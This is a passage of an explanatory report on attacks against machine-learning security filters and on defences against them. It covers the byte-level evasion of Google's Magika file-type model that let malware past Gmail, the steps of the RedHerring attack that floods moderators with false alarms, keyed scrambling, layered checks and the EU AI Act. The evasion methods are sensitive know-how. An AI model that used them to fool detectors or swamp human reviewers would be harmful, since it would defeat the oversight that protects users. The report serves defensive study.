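None of the attacks evaded MalSets, as the proof guarantees, but its F1 score was a fifth lower than that of the same design without the constraint. Updating the unconstrained version monthly on altered apps restored much of its performance. Its score fell to 0.30, however, when the attacker also made it classify the altered apps as harmless with high confidence, so that analysts were less likely to select them for labelling. F1 depends on the share of malware in the test, so these scores are not comparable with Incer and colleagues' detection rates.

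Some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid, because no feature can lower a monotone detector's score. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one plus others, the detector must score the harmless app at least as high. With a fixed list of 10,000 strings, this problem affected 32% of the malware. Using every string reduced the figure to 3%.

Better features may help more than a cleverer scoring rule. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove that any classifier that resists a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotone classifier working on suitably processed features. They propose a system that learns this processing together with the classifier.

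### Changes outside the proof

A monotone detector gives no guarantee if the attacker removes or hides the features that made a file look malicious. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can do this but did not test it. Removing malicious features without breaking the malware is still generally difficult, but Yang and colleagues' attack on commercial antivirus products rewrote each file rather than adding to it, disguising the decisive parts and restoring them when the program ran.

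The guarantee also does not protect harmless programs from being flagged. Anyone who can add suspicious features to a harmless program can raise its score, and a monotone detector cannot use the program's innocent features to offset them. Monotonicity also does not prevent poisoning, in which an attacker might put such programs into the training data so that the detector learns to ignore the suspicious features.

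Incer and colleagues' detector also became less accurate over time. The version trained on data up to March 2013 caught 57% of malware at first but only 44% in June 2014, while its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%. The proof still held, because it covers altered versions of malware that the detector already catches, but not new malware that it has never recognised.

A certified radius for images can exclude changes that hardly anyone would notice, such as a shift of one pixel, and include others that alter the meaning. In a small scanned document, for example, darkening a few pixels can turn a 3 into an 8. A classifier certified against that change would have to keep reading the digit as a 3.

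## How can a security system be built around a classifier that can be fooled?

Neither adversarial training nor a proof of robustness covers every change an attacker can make, so the rest of the system has to limit the harm when its classifier is wrong. Tekeste and colleagues treat robustness as a property of the model and safety as a property of the whole system, which means a system may prevent harm even if its model remains vulnerable. Conversely, a good malware scanner is useless if an error elsewhere in the system keeps a malicious file from reaching it.

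### How a wrong label got malware through Gmail

Nasr and colleagues found a weakness of this kind in Gmail. The most thorough scanners are too slow and expensive to run on every attachment, so Gmail works in stages:

1. A fast scan looks for signatures of known malware.
2. Magika, the small neural network that Google had published, helps older rule-based tools identify the file's type.
3. The system sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type.

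Google reported that Magika identified file types 12% better than the earlier rules (measured by F1), and that 11% more files reached the specialised document scanners. But the scanners now depended on Magika to send them the right files. Suppose the right scanner catches 95% of malicious PDFs and the wrong one catches 5%. If Magika mislabels 1% of the malicious PDFs, the system still catches 94%. If an attacker can get 90% mislabelled, the system catches only 14% with the same two scanners.

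Magika reads 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. This keeps it fast but lets an attacker ignore the rest of the file. Many formats have bytes that can be changed freely in the parts Magika reads, such as comments or descriptive text. The attack used the model's gradient to find which of these bytes affected the label most, and changed them one at a time.

Nasr and colleagues first altered files without requiring that they still open. Changing five bytes made Magika mislabel 90% of 1,130 files, which covered 113 types. They then changed only bytes that can be altered without breaking the file, in seven common formats including PDF, ZIP and Word. Changing 13 bytes, less than 1% of what Magika reads, gave the same success rate. With no limit on the number of bytes, the attack always succeeded. The team confirmed that the malware still worked in the files it used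 for its Gmail demonstration, but did not confirm this for the other files.

The full system was harder to fool than Magika alone. Gmail refused Windows programs with their usual file extension, and it seemed to send any file with a PDF extension to the PDF scanner whatever Magika's label. The demonstration therefore needed a malicious PDF that had no extension, that popular antivirus scanners did not recognise, and that the older file-type tools also misidentified. Without its extension, the file opened normally on one version of Linux, but other systems might fail to open it, and the attacker might then have to persuade the victim to restore the extension.

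These conditions make the attack less practical than one would expect from the 90% figure. They also allow a precaution that adds little scanning. The system can send a file to several scanners whenever the evidence about its type is missing or contradictory. If that applied to 3% of files and each went to ten scanners, the system would run an average of 1.27 scans per file instead of one. The precaution would fail if the attacker could make all the evidence indicate the same wrong type.

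### Defending the file-type model

Google could not withdraw the published model, so Nasr and colleagues looked for a private version that would withstand attacks on the public one. They assumed the attacker knew the defence and could train substitute models on similar data, but did not have the private model's parameters or secrets.

| Change to the private model | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
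| Retraining from a different random start | 35% of attacks succeeded at 10 bytes, using one substitute | Success approached that of a direct attack as the number of substitutes grew |
| Reading different parts of the file | Far fewer attacks succeeded, using one substitute | Success rose above 90% with many substitutes |
| Adversarial training | The model resisted changes no larger than those used in training | Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when training used 10-byte changes, and below 90% with 15 |
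| Scrambling the bytes with a secret key | 20% of attacks succeeded at 50 bytes, using 512 substitutes | Larger changes and direct queries could still work |

Retraining helps little against a patient attacker because an input that fools many substitute models probably exploits something they all learned, and the private model has probably learned it too. Changing the network's design had the same weakness, as did training the public model to have different gradients from the private one.

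Hiding which bytes the model reads gave the attacker more to guess, but the number of sensible choices is limited. The team trained up to 4,096 substitute models, each based on a different guess. An attacker could also narrow the possibilities by sending test files and watching how the system classified them.

The drop in accuracy from adversarial training is more serious than it looks. A fall from 99% to 97% triples the errors, so a service that handled a million attachments a day would mislabel 30,000 instead of 10,000. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had allowed for still succeeded almost every time.

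#### Scrambling with a secret key

The defence that Google adopted borrows from AES, a standard encryption method that scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes. Full AES scrambles each block in at least ten rounds, so changing one bit changes the whole block, which would make a classifier far too sensitive to tiny differences between files. Nasr and colleagues therefore applied a single round to Magika's 1,536 bytes and trained the private model on the result. The same block always scrambles to the same values under a given key, so the model can still learn what the start of a PDF looks like after scrambling.

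An attacker without the key can train substitutes with other keys, but a change that misleads those substitutes has a different effect after it is scrambled with the real key. Scrambling takes less than a millionth of a second per file. Additional rounds lowered accuracy sharply.

The defence does not stop an attacker who obtains the key and the model's parameters, or one who can send enough test files to search directly for a change that works. Large changes can work even if the attacker picks them at random, and criminals are not limited to the 50 bytes that the test uses as a measure of difficulty. Most common binary formats can hold more than 1,000 free bytes near the beginning of the file, and hardly anyone will notice how many of them have changed.

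The comparison with the other defences is also slightly uneven, because the attack on the keyed model used 512 substitutes and the attack on hidden byte positions used up to 4,096. But Nasr and colleagues aimed only to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the system, so that an attacker would gain more by working on the malware scanners themselves.

### Should security models be public?

Publishing Magika made the attack much easier. If the model had been private, an attacker would have had to build substitute models or test files on Gmail, where Google might notice.

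However, keeping a model private does not make it safe. Cylance's malware detector was a closed product when researchers found the text that got malware past it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar case in which researchers evaded the security company Proofpoint's email protection by training their own copy of its model and using what they learned from the copy against the real system.

Publication also brings in people who look for faults and report them. Magika's developers had said that it was not designed to resist attacks and had invited others to send adversarial examples. That openness led to the Gmail study, which resulted in a fix before any known criminal use of the attack. The study's researchers worked for Google, so they are well informed about its decision to publish, but not impartial. They released the defence code but withheld the attack code.

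Cryptographers have long published their methods and kept only a short key secret. The new version of Magika takes a similar approach, with a public model and a keyed one that Gmail uses. Nasr and colleagues report that the public model gives an attacker no advantage, though they base this on their own tests. A leaked key would be harder to replace than a leaked password, because the keyed model would need retraining on bytes scrambled with the new key.

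Publishing a security tool's design is therefore easier to justify than publishing the exact parameters in use. Outside researchers can learn a good deal from a model with the same design but different parameters, while criminals have to do more work to fool the one in use. Given the retraining result, relying on that difference alone would be risky.

### Layers that fail separately

Gmail's file-type model and its scanners form a chain, in which one error can defeat everything after it. Layers work differently, because each one examines the input and has its own chance to stop it. For two layers, A and B,

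share missed by both = share missed by A × share of those that B also misses

Suppose two layers, A and B, each miss 10% of malicious messages. If their errors are independent, B also misses 10% of what A missed, so only 1% gets past both. If B misses half of what A missed, 5% gets through. If they tend to miss the same messages, as much as 10% can get through, in which case B stops nothing that A missed. For the mail service with 10,000 malicious messages a day, 100 would get through if the errors were independent, and 1,000 if both layers missed the same messages.

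Two learned models often work poorly as paired layers, because attacks transfer between models trained for the same task. Their errors may therefore coincide under attack even if they look independent on ordinary mail. Measuring each layer's detection rate separately doesn't reveal this, so a defender has to attack one layer and run the successful inputs through the other.

If the system blocks a message when either of two layers flags it, an attacker has to fool both, but false alarms add up. Two layers that each raise 990 false alarms a day could raise up to 1,980 between them. Blocking only messages that both layers flag would reduce false alarms, but the attacker would then need to fool only one layer.

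#### Different kinds of evidence

Layers are less likely to fail on the same input if they examine different things. An invisible character in the word "funding" has no effect on a check of the sender's domain, and Microsoft credits such checks with much of its success against the 2026 campaign. Similarly, harmless material added to a program file does not mislead a monitor that watches the program run.

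Identity checks show the risk of trusting one kind of evidence. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that verified identities for several US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. Vassilev and colleagues report that people wore masks or used deepfakes and pictures of others to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, prosecutors said a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Checking the licence details with the issuing authority would use evidence that a wig cannot change.

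Feeding several kinds of evidence into one model does not give the same protection as running separate checks. Vassilev and colleagues warn that models which combine inputs such as text and images can still fail when an attacker alters only one of them. Researchers have also built attacks that alter both together. Altering one input can be enough when a model adds up weighted evidence. If a malicious link adds 3 to a message's score and innocent words subtract 5, the words outweigh the link. The words would not affect a separate link check that can block the message by itself.

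### Limiting what attackers can learn

Many attacks depend on feedback. An attacker can test files on Gmail by sending them to a second account and seeing which ones arrive. A service can slow this by limiting how many items each account may submit and by never revealing the classifier's score.

If each account can make 20 queries a day, an attack that needs 1,000 queries takes 50 days from one account but only one day from 50 accounts. The limit therefore works only if new accounts are hard to obtain or the service can recognise accounts that act together. Near-identical files from seemingly unrelated accounts are one possible sign of this. Query limits don't prevent transfer attacks.

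### Attacks on the alarm system

Building a second model to recognise adversarial examples and send them to a person has proved as hard as making the classifier itself robust. Vassilev and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner, who got past ten such detectors, and Florian Tramèr, whose later theoretical work showed that the two problems are equivalent.

An attacker can also make the detector raise too many alarms. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes a website where a classifier checks every post and a separate detector checks the posts that pass for signs of tampering. If the detector raises an alarm, a human moderator examines the post. The attack alters a text so that the detector raises an alarm while the classifier still labels the text correctly. The moderator finds nothing wrong, and after enough of these cases may stop trusting the detector or run out of time for real attacks.

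One of the detectors that Rusert attacked replaces rare words with common synonyms and compares the classifier's confidence before and after. If confidence in the original label drops by more than 0.05, it reports an attack. This makes sense because word-substitution attacks often rely on unusual words. RedHerring works against it as follows:

1. Remove each word in turn to find the one that matters most to the classifier.
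2. Ask a language model for words that could plausibly go beside it.
3. Add a word that triggers the detector but leaves the classifier's answer correct.
4. If none does, keep the one that moves the detector's score furthest and continue with the next most important word.

Rusert tested the attack on news stories and film reviews with three detectors. On average, the detectors' accuracy fell by 39 to 62 percentage points, depending on the detector, while the classifiers' accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points. In one test on news stories, the synonym-based detector raised false alarms on 18% of the original texts and 68% of the altered ones. Even a rate of 18% would be far too high for a busy website.

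Three people then judged 40 texts of each kind while seeing the classifier's and the detector's answers. By majority vote, they agreed with the detector on 87% of untouched texts and 67% of texts altered to fool the classifier, but on only 41% of the RedHerring texts. This is modest evidence of lost trust, because the sample was small and the three often disagreed with one another. The detector was in a sense right about the RedHerring texts, since someone had tampered with them, but they count as false alarms because the tampering did no harm to the classifier.

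The attack needs confidence scores from both models, which a website would not normally show to its users. An attacker might be able to use substitute models instead, but Rusert did not test that.

#### Protecting the moderators' time

Suppose moderators can examine 2,000 posts a day and the detector normally flags 1,000, of which 200 are real attacks. The moderators can check every flagged post. If someone submits another 4,000 posts that set off the detector, the queue grows to 5,000, and moderators who pick posts at random would reach only about 80 of the 200 real attacks. Malware that makes an AI analyst refuse to answer could fill a review queue in the same way.

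Rusert suggests ignoring the detector when the classifier's confidence is very high, since an attack that has only just changed the classifier's answer usually leaves its confidence low. With a cut-off of about 90% confidence, the synonym-based detector's accuracy on RedHerring texts from the news collection rose from 35% to 83%, but its detection of ordinary attacks fell from 97% to 89%.

That is a good trade-off in this test, but attackers could exploit it by altering a text until the classifier is confidently wrong, and the system will then ignore the alarm. Rusert used a standard word-substitution attack that did not try to do this. Training one of the detectors on RedHerring texts helped much less, and that detector's accuracy against a fresh attack stayed below 17%.

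Grouping alarms by account may be safer than discarding them. If 20 new accounts produced the 4,000 extra posts, a moderator could examine a few from each and restrict the accounts, leaving time for the rest of the queue. The system should also reserve some of the moderators' time for posts no model has flagged.

### Finding out that a filter has failed

Random checks of accepted items can reveal evasion that triggers no alarm. In the mail service example, the filter normally lets through almost a million messages a day, 100 of them malicious. If staff examine 1,000 accepted messages chosen at random each day, they will find about one malicious message every ten days. If an evasion attack raises the number missed to 5,000 a day, they will find about five a day.

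Random checks are much less useful against rare attacks. A single malicious file sent to one company will almost certainly not be in the sample, so the defender has to rely on a later layer, such as a monitor on the recipient's computer. When that layer catches something, the defender can use a record of every earlier verdict to find which component failed. In a case like the Gmail demonstration, the record would show that the PDF scanner never received the file.

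The operator can then search for similar messages that have already got through and withdraw them, as well as retrain the model. Retraining alone would leave those messages in people's inboxes.

### What standards and the law require

The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary guidance, and each organisation decides how much risk to accept. It advises people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves and to measure its robustness and accuracy together. Adversarial testing before release can make an attack require more resources than many attackers have, but it cannot guarantee safety. Organisations may therefore need other safeguards, and should combine defences for learned models with ordinary secure software practice.

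*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Makers may also use backup systems and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness.

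Article 15 sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with the terms machine-learning researchers use. Without agreed tests, two makers could both claim an appropriate level of robustness after testing their systems against attacks of very different strength.

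The article probably does not cover most of the filters that people meet every day. A system can count as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. The European Commission explains that the product must also require an outside assessment before sale. Other systems qualify because of their use, for example as safety components of critical infrastructure such as water supplies. But a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity from that group, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

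It is less certain whether security components in connected devices count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a document in which the Commission expected that they would. That report appears to predate a 2026 amendment to the Act, published on EUR-Lex, which narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu also covers components whose failure would endanger people or property. A malware scanner in a medical device might still meet the definition, but a spam filter for office email probably would not.

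The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Some high-risk systems also fall under the EU's general cybersecurity rules for digital products. *Recital 77* of the Act allows their makers to meet its cybersecurity requirements by meeting the essential requirements of those rules, but the makers must still satisfy the Act's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness.
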